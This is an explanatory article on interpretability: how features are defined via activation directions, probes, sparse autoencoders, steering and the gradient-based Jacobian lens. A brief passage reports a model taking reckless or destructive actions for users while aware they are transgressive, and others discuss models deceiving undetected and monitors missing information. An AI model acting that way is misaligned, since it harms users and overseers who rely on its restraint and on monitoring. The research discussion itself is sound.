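# What Counts as a Feature in a Neural Network: Activation Directions and Gradient-Based Definitions

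## Activations, probes, dictionaries and Jacobians

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, and "feature" is its name for the units that researchers hope to find there. In a language model, a feature is roughly whatever inside the network corresponds to a concept, such as a colour, a language or an animal. Researchers mostly agree on that much, but they disagree on what exactly to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an experiment on one of Anthropic's Claude models that used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is "8". The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet it is hard to see how a network could get from webs to eight without representing spiders along the way. Competing definitions of a feature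 differ on what in the network counts as the feature "spider".

A neural network contains only numbers, so a feature must be some pattern of numbers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called "features": single neurons, directions in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input), entries of a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out one behaviour). The dispute over definitions is mainly about directions. Some researchers find them from the activations themselves, and others from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

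### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both compute something from it and add the result back:

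h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. The vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. When researchers speak of a model's activation at some layer, they usually mean the value of this vector at one token position.

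After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit gets the highest probability. On the spider prompt, a model that answers correctly gives "8" the highest logit.

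The simplest place to look for "spider" would be a single neuron, ideally one whose value is high for spiders and zero for everything else. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and an activation function then keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no apparent connection. The case for single entries is even weaker in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A concept confined to entry 17 before the rotation would be spread over many entries afterwards.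 Since no entry is special in the architecture, researchers began looking for concepts in directions instead.

### Reading a concept along a direction

A direction is a vector of length one, written v̂. The projection of an activation h onto v̂ is the dot product h·v̂, which measures how far h extends in that direction.

The difference-of-means method finds a direction by subtracting the average activation over one set of texts from the average over another. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and the activation at some layer averaged (4, 5) over texts about spiders and (1, 1) over other texts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection on this direction is 6.4 for the spider average and 1.4 for the other average. If a new text produces the activation (2, 1), its projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, which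 is close to the average for the other texts.

A linear probe instead gets its direction by training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique. The researcher collects activations, labels each one ("spider" or "no spider"), and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b predicts the label. The network stays frozen. A probe and a difference of means can return different vectors on the same data. The difference of means joins the centres of the two groups, whereas the probe is trained to find the w that best separates them, which may mean giving less weight to a direction in which both groups vary a lot.

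A probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the property. Fitting the probe doesn't use any layers after the chosen one, so deleting them would not change the probe.

### Dictionaries

Probes and differences of means can only find a concept, such as "spider", that someone has already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It assumes that an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a very large set, with a different few for each input. The set can contain more directions than the vector has entries, because directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can be nearly rather than exactly perpendicular. Fitting more directions than dimensions into a space this way is called superposition.

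An SAE is a small network with two halves, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function, which yields a long list of coefficients z. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training minimises

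‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard it pushes. For a residual stream of 4,000 entries and an expansion factor of 8, the dictionary would have 32,000 entries, of which only a small number are active on any one token.

The SAE could lower the penalty in this objective without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all its coefficients and lengthening the decoder's vectors to compensate. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder vector at one.

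Each dictionary entry has two vectors. Its encoder direction is a row of the first matrix and determines which activations switch the entry on. Its decoder direction is a column of the second matrix and is the vector that the entry contributes to the reconstruction. People tend to use "the feature direction" to mean the decoder direction, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does. The two directions can differ because the encoder has to tell overlapping entries apart, while the decoder only has to rebuild the activation as a sum of entries.

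A person or another model still supplies the label for a dictionary entry, by looking at the texts on which the entry is active and deciding that, for example, "spider" is a fair description. The training objective, like that of a probe, has no term for the model's output. It measures how well a few vectors reproduce the activation, regardless of how later layers use it.

### Steering and ablation

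With a direction in hand, a researcher can also change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the vector:

h ← h + αv̂

In the two-entry example, steering the activation (2, 1) with α = 5 gives (5, 5), and the projection on the spider direction rises from 2 to 7. The rest of the model then runs on the altered vector, and the researcher observes the effect on the output.

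Ablation removes the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the common formula

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

which subtracts exactly as much of v̂ as the activation contains. For (2, 1) the result is (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on v̂ is zero. Researchers often apply this at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write the same direction back into the stream. Steering asks whether a direction is enough to bring about some behaviour; ablation asks whether the behaviour depends on it.

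Both operations work with any vector, whether it is a probe's weight vector, a difference of means, a decoder direction or a gradient. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models represent that they are being tested. It builds one vector per layer from 16 pairs of prompts, then uses it at length one as a probe and rescaled to the typical size of an activation as a steering vector. Using the same vector for both is very common, and it assumes that a direction that works for reading a concept is also a good one for writing it.

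### Gradients and Jacobians

The alternative is to begin with the effect on the output. This needs some calculus, and a pair of functions that Parr and Howard (2018), in *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning*, use for teaching is enough to show it:

f(x, y) = 3x²y

g(x, y) = 2x + y⁸

The gradient of f lists how fast f changes as each input changes with the other held fixed. Here it is (6xy, 3x²). At x = 1, y = 1 it is (6, 3), so a small increase in x raises f by about six times as much, and a small increase in y raises f by about three times as much. The gradient is also a direction, and among all small steps of a given length from that point, the step along (6, 3) increases f the most.

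The gradient of g is (2, 8y⁷), which at the same point is (2, 8). Stacking the two gradients gives the Jacobian:

| | change in x | change in y |
|---|---|---|
| effect on f | 6 | 3 |
| effect on g | 2 | 8 |

Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the inputs gives a prediction of the change in both outputs. If y goes from 1 to 1.01, the predicted increase in g is 0.08 and the true increase is about 0.083. For a large step, the prediction can fail badly. If y goes from 1 to 1.5, the predicted increase in g is 4, but the true increase is about 24.6. When people say that a result holds "to first order", they mean that it is a good approximation for small changes but may not be for large ones.

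The Jacobian also depends on the point where it is evaluated. At x = 2, y = 1, the gradient of f is (12, 12) instead of (6, 3). The obvious way to get a single matrix for all points is to average the Jacobians. Over those two points, the average top row is (9, 7.5), which doesn't equal the gradient of f at either point, while the bottom row stays at (2, 8).

The same applies to a transformer. The inputs are now the entries of the residual stream at some middle layer, and the outputs are its entries after the last layer. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the Jacobian has 16 million numbers. It differs from prompt to prompt, as it did between the two points.

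A logit is a weighted sum of the final entries, with the unembedding row as the weights, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. If f and g are the two final entries, the rescaling is left out, and the unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0.5), then the logit's gradient at x = 1, y = 1 is 1 × (6, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 8) = (7, 7). This vector is in the same space as the middle-layer activation, and a small push along it raises the "spider" logit faster than an equal push in any other direction. Computing it requires no labelled examples of spider texts. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues averages the Jacobian over many prompts to get one direction per vocabulary token.

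### The two definitions

Both definitions treat a feature as a direction in activation space. Under the activation-based definition, an observer can read a concept along that direction from the activations alone, while under the gradient-based definition, a small change along it alters the network's output. Murphy and Brostow (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* between what models represent and how they act on their representations.

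Barez and colleagues define a feature as one whose activation is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This is hard to fault as an ideal, but it doesn't settle what counts as the feature when one direction predicts best and another has the larger effect, which is the case much of the disagreement is about.

The activation-based definition may be enough for detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind now runs misuse probes of this kind in user-facing versions of Gemini. Such probes can need little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway and the simplest probe adds only a dot product at each token and an average over the prompt. The operator wants to know what is in the request, so if the activations reveal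 that, it matters little whether the model itself uses the direction the probe reads.

Claims about the model's own conduct require more evidence. Anthropic's system card of June 2026, a safety report on its Claude models, states that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. "Aware" could mean only that an observer can read "transgressive" from the activations, which could be true even if nothing downstream responds to that information. The stronger claim that the information affects what the model does next requires evidence of that effect.

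A developer who tries to remove a behaviour by ablating the direction that a probe found may fail because the later layers respond to a different direction. Gradients, by contrast, identify directions in which a small step changes the output, usually on average over many contexts. A monitor built on them could therefore miss information that this layer encodes but the model uses only under rare conditions.

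## Features as directions in activation space

The activation-based definition rests on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture about how networks store information. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, gave the version most researchers cite, which is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 149 new papers that used the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis, rather than test it, to justify a probe or an SAE. The name covers at least three claims, which need different evidence.

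### Three claims under one name

One claim is that a linear probe can read the concept from the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear accessibility. They separate it from linear representation, the claim that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

Here zᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i in the text x, and aᵢ is the vector that this concept always adds.

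A linear probe can recover a concept even if the model doesn't represent it along a fixed direction. Suppose a concept of strength z produces the activation (z, z²). The first entry equals z, so the probe recovers the concept perfectly, but the activation moves along a parabola as z grows and has no fixed direction. Conversely, a model can represent each concept with a fixed vector but add up so many of them that no weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers any one concept cleanly.

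Even where both claims hold, the vector that adds a concept may differ from the vector used to read it, as an SAE's decoder and encoder directions do. A concept's "direction" could therefore mean either vector. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), a text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its projection on the cat vector is 2.6, which is too high because the happy vector points partly the same way. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the happy vector, so it gives the correct strength, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

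*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space, and the strong one is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thinks there is now considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis and calls the strong one much more speculative.

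Lee and colleagues object to the weak form for a different reason. They argue that nothing could refute it, because anyone shown a counterexample can reply that it was not one of the "some" features the claim covers. They would prefer researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to say whether they are claiming that the feature can be read at that layer or that the model uses it.

The choice of feature affects whether a model's representation looks linear. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as "my piece" or "your piece" were right 99% of the time, so the board can be read linearly from the model's activations. Researchers had first tried linear probes that classified pieces as black or white, which were right only 62–75% of the time. That result alone would have suggested that the model stores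 the board in some non-linear way.

### The case for directions

The best theoretical argument that features are directions comes from the architecture. Every neuron and attention head first takes weighted sums of the residual stream. If a concept lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas a curved or scrambled code would need more layers to decode. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes this argument. The stream's additive form also makes concepts easy to write, since a layer can record "spider" by adding one vector, whatever the stream already holds.

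Researchers have found many such directions experimentally. Lee and colleagues' survey includes movie-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, truthfulness and sycophancy. For many of these, researchers have both read the concept with a probe and changed the output by steering. Anthropic found a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and raising its coefficient turned the model's answers towards the bridge. Probing results tend to be clearest in middle layers, but the mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern the last layer. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

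Researchers have failed to find directions for some concepts. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two open models, they found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives. The difference seems to correlate with how often the two names occur together in the training data. The failure is some evidence against the view that every concept has a direction, but it is consistent with the weak hypothesis.

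### More features than dimensions

A language model surely distinguishes more concepts than its residual stream has entries, so it would need superposition, which comes at the cost of a small error. The following eight vectors of length one all fit into four dimensions:

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
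| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

Vectors in the same group are perpendicular. The dot product of a vector from group A with one from group B is ½ or −½.

Let the first two vectors of group A stand for "spider" and "Monday", and the first of group B for "French". An English text about spiders has the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), and its projection on the French vector is 0.5 rather than 0. This error is called interference. A neuron can remove it with a threshold. If the neuron subtracts 0.6 from the projection and sets negative results to zero, the spider text gives 0 and a French text gives 0.4. But an English text about spiders on a Monday has the activation (1, 1, 0, 0). Its projection on the French vector is 1, the same as a French text's, so no threshold can separate the two.

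The same construction in 4,096 dimensions gives 8,192 directions, with interference of at most 1/64 between any two. To produce a false "French" signal at full strength, 64 other concepts would have to be active at full strength, with all their interference having the same sign. Superposition therefore works when only a few concepts are active at a time, which is plausible for language because any one sentence involves few concepts.

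Random directions allow far more than a doubling of the number of features. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active on any input, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature linearly within a fixed error. Squaring the total number of features therefore only doubles the dimensions given by this formula, while doubling the number of active features quadruples them. They also prove that no other arrangement can use much fewer dimensions. A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so a sum of fixed vectors can contain all the information about the features even when linear probes can't recover it.

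### From superposition to dictionaries

If activations are sparse sums of unknown vectors, we can try to find those vectors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes this as an instance of dictionary learning, the problem that SAEs try to solve. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, cannot solve this problem because it never returns more directions than there are dimensions.

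In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which the search has a single right answer. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed, well-spread vectors, called atoms, with at most K active at once, and that the combinations and strengths of atoms vary enough. Under these assumptions, no comparable dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K entries at a time, and any dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least 2K of them.

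The intuition is an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when both are present, but to describe a tree without a sidewalk, the speaker has to say "sidewalktree" and then subtract the sidewalk.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and only approximate the activations. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough dictionary still recovers the most common atoms, and that the recovered set grows with the dictionary. Two testable consequences are that entries in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and that dictionaries built from different texts should overlap.

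They tested it on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. They used 90 million training texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Two entries counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance, because in the 3,072 dimensions of the smaller embedding two random directions almost never have a cosine above 0.1.

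In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had matches at all five larger dictionary sizes. Dictionaries from different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For PCA, the overlap was at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the texts does not explain the overlap between dictionaries.

The experiment also provides evidence about feature splitting, in which a broad entry in a small dictionary breaks up into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Earlier researchers had seen this happen, which suggested that the "features" were only a matter of resolution. Peng and colleagues followed an entry for words that begin with "a". It got worse as the dictionary grew but recovered at the largest sizes, alongside entries for particular two-letter beginnings. The decline disappeared when they let the smaller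 dictionaries use as many entries per text as the largest, so splitting may largely be a side effect of too strict a sparsity limit. The largest dictionary for Google's embedding model contained entries at several levels of generality, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

This is the strongest recent evidence that activations have a fixed set of parts, at least in these two models. It doesn't show whether the models use these directions, because an embedding is the last thing its model computes, so no later layer could respond to them.

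### Whether dictionaries agree across seeds

If SAEs find the features a model truly uses, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that they often don't. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

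The disagreement varies widely between entries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on the residual stream of GPT-2, varying only the seed. About 52% of the entries in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, an entry had a match in roughly three quarters of the other dictionaries, which is probably the fairest figure to compare with the 30%. The two experiments used different models, and the Llama dictionary was eight times larger, so it had to include rarer features, for which the theory of atoms would also predict less agreement.

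Unstable entries have less effect on the model's predictions than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random samples of both kinds from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable entries because these are active less often. Deleting the unstable entries barely changed the model's next-word predictions, while deleting the stable ones clearly damaged them. The automatic descriptions of the entries also differ, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable entries and 11% of those for stable ones.

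As a group, the unstable entries occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they are less arbitrary than they look. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in directions spread across a 32-dimensional space, and twenty more all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the eighty almost every time, but entries for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of entries could describe the plane equally well.

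Longer training reduced the share of unstable SAE entries to about 8%, where it levelled off. An older type of SAE that uses the λ‖z‖₁ penalty had almost no unstable entries, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer type at similar sparsity. In networks that solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35 between the best-matched entries of different runs.

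As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of the dictionary entries reappeared across seeds, yet automatic labelling still gave many of the entries high scores. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that an entry is a real feature, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### Features that fill a plane or a curve

Another objection is that some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of similar dictionary entries in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and examined the activations that each group reconstructs. In both models, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

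A plane is only worth treating as a single feature if it doesn't break down into simpler parts. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A circle can't be divided in either way. Its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x narrows y to two values.

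Engels and colleagues then checked whether the models use the circle. On 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

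Whether this contradicts the hypothesis depends on the version. Each day can still be linearly accessible. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart on an even circle, so on Monday's own direction Monday scores 1 and the next-best days score 0.62, and a probe with a threshold between the two picks out Monday. Activations can also still be sums of features if small planes replace some of the lines, as Engels and colleagues propose. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) describes the hypothesis as making a stronger claim, that each coherent concept has one unique direction. That claim fails because "day of the week" is a coherent concept that one direction cannot represent.

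The circle may be less continuous than it appears. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between Monday and Tuesday represent anything in the model. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven days' average activations in Llama-3.1-8B and moved along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured sensitivity by the overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28. Sensitivity dipped at each of the seven days, and these low regions extended outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel.

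Positions between two days on the ring did not appear to represent time of day or uncertainty about which day was meant. Mentioning an hour shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases like "very rainy" did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved 21–27% closer to the centre.

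This result is close to what the view of features as directions would predict. Each day has its own direction, and length reflects confidence, but the directions are also arranged in order, which the view would not predict. Gupta and colleagues caution that colours or temperatures might behave differently because, unlike them, days are discrete. Researchers also do not fully understand why some regions are less sensitive than others.

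Other shapes are harder to describe in terms of directions. The counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list include numbers represented on a spiral in several language models, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. In the recurrent network, the distance from the centre varies with the token's position, so a direction alone does not determine the position.

SAE dictionaries can represent curves, though the results may mislead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE may represent the flat space containing the whole curve with a small group of entries, or may use many entries that each respond to one short stretch of the curve. Someone who reads the labels of such entries one by one would see unrelated features and miss the curve.

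### Directions that change their meaning with strength

The hypothesis treats the length of a vector as the strength of a concept, so a longer vector should represent more of the same concept. This can fail because neural networks are not linear. Suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 4). An activation of strength x = 1 produces (1, 0). At x = 4 it produces (4, 4), which points in a different direction and so, under the hypothesis, represents a different concept.

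In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed an alternative to treating directions as features, called the polytope lens. Each ReLU neuron divides the activation space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into a huge number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes, and inside each region the network computes a single linear map plus a constant. They propose groups of neighbouring regions as the basic units. When they scaled up an image classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, which left the direction unchanged, the network changed its answer to cheetah.

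Their tests gave the idea mixed support. Boundaries between regions were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They also expected dense boundaries wherever scaling an activation changed the predicted class, but found many such changes in places with few boundaries. The directions they extracted by a standard factorisation method mostly had a single meaning across regions. They said they were not sure the extra complexity was worth it.

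A direction probably keeps its meaning only over a limited range of strengths, so steering with large multiples of a vector may not have the intended effect. Gradients have a similar limit, because the Jacobian is constant within a linear region and changes at the boundary.

### Whether everything is a direction

Smith argues against the strong hypothesis, partly by considering the dictionaries that SAEs learn. For example, a model might store coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". A sparsity penalty would favour this dictionary because it needs only one active entry per image, where the model uses two directions. This dictionary would describe the activations perfectly but get the model's variables wrong.

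Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the strengths of the atoms vary freely. That assumption fails if redness and roundness are each either fully present or absent. The nine entries might still be useful, much as an engineer can test a program case by case without knowing how its author wrote it. But they would be a bad guide to new cases. If the SAE's training data contained no blue squares, the dictionary would have no entry for them, even though the model could already represent them.

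Smith's other argument, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. A chess program may move its knights correctly because many small parts interact, without any part that represents the rule. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero often chooses one move over another because a long search favoured it, and the reason may not be stored anywhere in the network. If a language model's goals were like that, a complete catalogue of its directions would not include them.

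Combinations of features pose a smaller challenge. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) added a component to an SAE that can multiply features together, on the theory that "surprise" and "birthday" together mean something that neither adds alone. The first version of the component cut reconstruction error by 23%, but its linear part supplied about 95% of the correction. So there is some non-linear structure, but only a modest amount, at least in this model.

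Defenders of the strong hypothesis can answer the argument about dictionaries. In the discussion under the post, Smith said that the strong form seems to predict that large enough dictionaries converge on a set of true features, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The persistence that Peng and colleagues found two years later is such evidence, although it leaves almost a third of the directions in a mid-sized dictionary unaccounted for. The argument from Dennett is harder to answer. One commenter pointed out that current methods can't distinguish a model with no direction for some concept from one whose directions stand for things people don't recognise.

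The difference between the weak and strong forms matters for safety work. *Toy Models of Superposition* raised the possibility of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. If only the weak form is true, researchers can still find and monitor a direction for deception, but a model could deceive people even if researchers searched the entire dictionary and found no such direction.

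## Features as directions of effect on the output: the Jacobian lens

Unlike probes and dictionaries, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, derives its directions from the layers after the one it reads. For each token in the vocabulary, it gives the direction at a chosen layer in which a small change to the activations most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method in July 2026 and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones that never appear in its output, such as "spider" in the prompt about the animal that spins webs.

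### Computing the matrix

A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream at that position. Through attention, it can also change the final residual stream at every later position t′. Earlier positions stay the same, because attention in these models only carries information forwards. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian, and the method averages them all:

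J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts and over all positions t and t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles a model's training data. This produces one square matrix per layer, a fixed linear substitute for everything the model does after that layer. For Sonnet 4.5, "final" means the residual stream just before the last layer. Including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier, perhaps because that layer mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

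To compute J, the program runs the model on a prompt and stores the residual stream at every layer. It then sums one entry of the final residual stream over all positions and backpropagates to find the gradient of this sum with respect to each stored activation. Averaging the gradient over the positions at layer ℓ gives one row of J for that layer, and the same backward pass gives the corresponding row for every other layer. The program repeats this for each entry of the final stream, then averages the matrices over prompts. This procedure avoids building a separate matrix for each pair of positions.

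Fitting the matrices for a model with 4,000 entries in its residual stream takes 4,000 backward passes per prompt, or four million for the full set of prompts, although a computer can run many of them together. The fitting happens only once per model, and reading an activation afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication. According to the online tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, fitting the matrices for a small version of Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, on 100 prompts took about 11 hours on a laptop.

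The published code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations have unusual statistics. Summing should make little difference, because if all pairs of positions have equal weight and all prompts have the same length, it only multiplies J by a constant, which the model's final rescaling cancels.

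### One vector per token

Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by J gives a new matrix, W_U J, which also has one row per token. These rows are the J-lens vectors. Murphy and Brostow write each of them in terms of the token's row u in W_U:

v = Jᵀu

Adding a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ changes the token's score by about v·δ on average, summed over the effects on the present position and all later ones. The error in this estimate shrinks with the square of δ's size. The paper derives this by treating the size of the final rescaling as fixed, so the estimate ignores any effect of δ on the rescaling. Like any gradient, v points in the direction of steepest increase.

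In the earlier example with the functions f and g, the Jacobian averaged over two points had the rows (9, 7.5) and (2, 8). If "spider" has the unembedding row (1, 0.5), its J-lens vector is (9, 7.5) + 0.5 × (2, 8) = (10, 11.5). If "web" has the unembedding row (0, 1), its J-lens vector is (2, 8).

To read an activation h, the researcher applies J, then the model's own rescaling and unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

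This gives a probability for every token, and the researcher looks at the most probable tokens. Apart from the rescaling, which is the same for all tokens, each token's score is the dot product h·v. For the activation (1, 3), "spider" scores 10 + 34.5 = 44.5 and "web" scores 2 + 24 = 26, so "spider" ranks first.

Each J-lens vector therefore works as a linear probe for its token, with weights that come from derivatives instead of labelled examples. Its token also gives it a name, which a dictionary entry lacks. But concepts without a single-token name have no vector. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it can only show up as the fragment "black".

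Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, demonstrates the method on the spider question. The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" is the top entry in its J-lens readout. In another example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

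### What the averaging keeps

On the spider prompt, a small push towards "spider" should make the model more likely to answer "8". The Jacobian from this prompt alone would therefore connect the spider direction with the token "8" as well as with "spider". But few texts contain a question about how many legs an animal has, while many could go on to mention a spider that the model already represents. Averaging over many texts should therefore weaken the connection with "8" and preserve the one with "spider". Gurnee and colleagues average to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of the concept in one context.

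The average is an unusual object, however, and may not resemble the Jacobian of any actual text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared the two in four open models and found that their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) could differ greatly. To explain what survives the averaging, they split the effect of a unit push v into three factors:

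‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the response in the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_lag, is high if the push has a similar effect on all later positions, and context coherence, ρ_context, is high if the push has a similar effect in different texts.

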